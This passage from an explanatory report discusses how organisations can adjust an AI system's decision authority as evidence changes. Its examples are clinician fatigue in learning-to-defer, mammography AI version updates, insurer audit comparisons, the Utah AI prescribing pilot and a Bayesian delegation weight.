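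A yearly figure also misses changes within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning, but only 71.7% in the late morning. A routing system that assumes their skill is fixed would keep sending them cases despite this drop.

Mou and colleagues' system updates its estimate of a person's performance based on whether their recent answers were correct. The method did better than standard learning to defer at recognising objects in pictures, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. The people were simulated, though some simulations were modelled on the declining accuracy of real annotators.

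The system learns whether a person is right only on the cases it sends them, so someone who has a bad hour may stop receiving cases and never get the chance to show they have recovered. Sending people some cases at random would prevent this. The method also needs correct answers quickly. An insurer's audit may take weeks, so the method is better suited to slow changes in skill than to tiredness on a single afternoon.

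### When the model changes

A model update can make the evidence for a rule out of date. MASAI used version 1.7 of the AI Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%.

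That is an improvement, but a score of 10 no longer identifies the same women. A clinic that kept MASAI's rule after the update would send a different set of mammograms to two readers. Before switching, the clinic should check what share of all mammograms the new version scores 10, since that determines the workload. Waiting for another trial is hardly practical, because interval cancers take two years to appear and the vendor may have released another version by then.

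The insurer can test an update with little manual review by running both versions on the same 10,000 past claims. If they give different answers on 400, an auditor needs to check only those, because the versions are either both right or both wrong on the rest. If the new version is right on 240 of the 400 and the old one on 160, the new version makes 80 fewer errors. The auditor should also split the 400 by category, since an update that helps on routine claims may do harm on unusual ones. Afterwards, the insurer has to recalculate any confidence threshold, and a short period of full review would show whether handlers use the new answers differently.

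Small adjustments need the same test. In Utah, physicians judged 31% of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But physicians checked the system before any such change, and the additional approvals would be cases that the earlier version referred to them. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the legal scholar Michelle Mello has warned of such "scope creep", where vendors may change a tool significantly after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

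### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

Alarms and stages change the AI's authority in jumps. A Bayesian policy changes it gradually, by updating an estimate of the AI's reliability after each new piece of evidence. In Matthew Dixon's *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, the organisation's final decision is a weighted average:

Decision = *α* × AI's recommendation + (1 − *α*) × recommendation of a validated process

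The weight *α* runs from 0, which gives the AI no influence, to 1, which gives it full control. It depends on the AI's past results and the possible damage from an error, and much less on the AI's stated confidence. It can be applied directly when the decision is a quantity, such as how much of a fund to put into shares. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an insurer approves a claim, *α* could instead be the share of claims that the AI decides.

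It is hard to decide how much old evidence should count. Suppose the insurer has 2,000 earlier audited claims with 160 errors, and a new audit finds 48 errors in 400. Pooling them gives an error rate of 8.7%, so the AI still looks better than staff. But if its true rate were still 8%, an audit this bad would happen only about once in 300 audits. Pooling hides the change because it treats the old claims as evidence about today's AI.

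If the insurer gives the old claims a fifth of their weight, so that they count as 32 errors in 400, the estimate rises to 10%. Discounting them further would make the policy react faster to real changes, but also to chance runs of errors. A model update is a good reason to discount old claims heavily.

Dixon compares a policy that plans ahead in this way with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. The planning policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler policy that pulled back towards the validated process at once did better. The comparison somewhat favours the planning policy, because Dixon designed it to maximise the same score that ranks the policies. The tests used synthetic data and a replay of past financial markets, where neither staff nor customers could change their behaviour in response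 to changes in the AI's authority.
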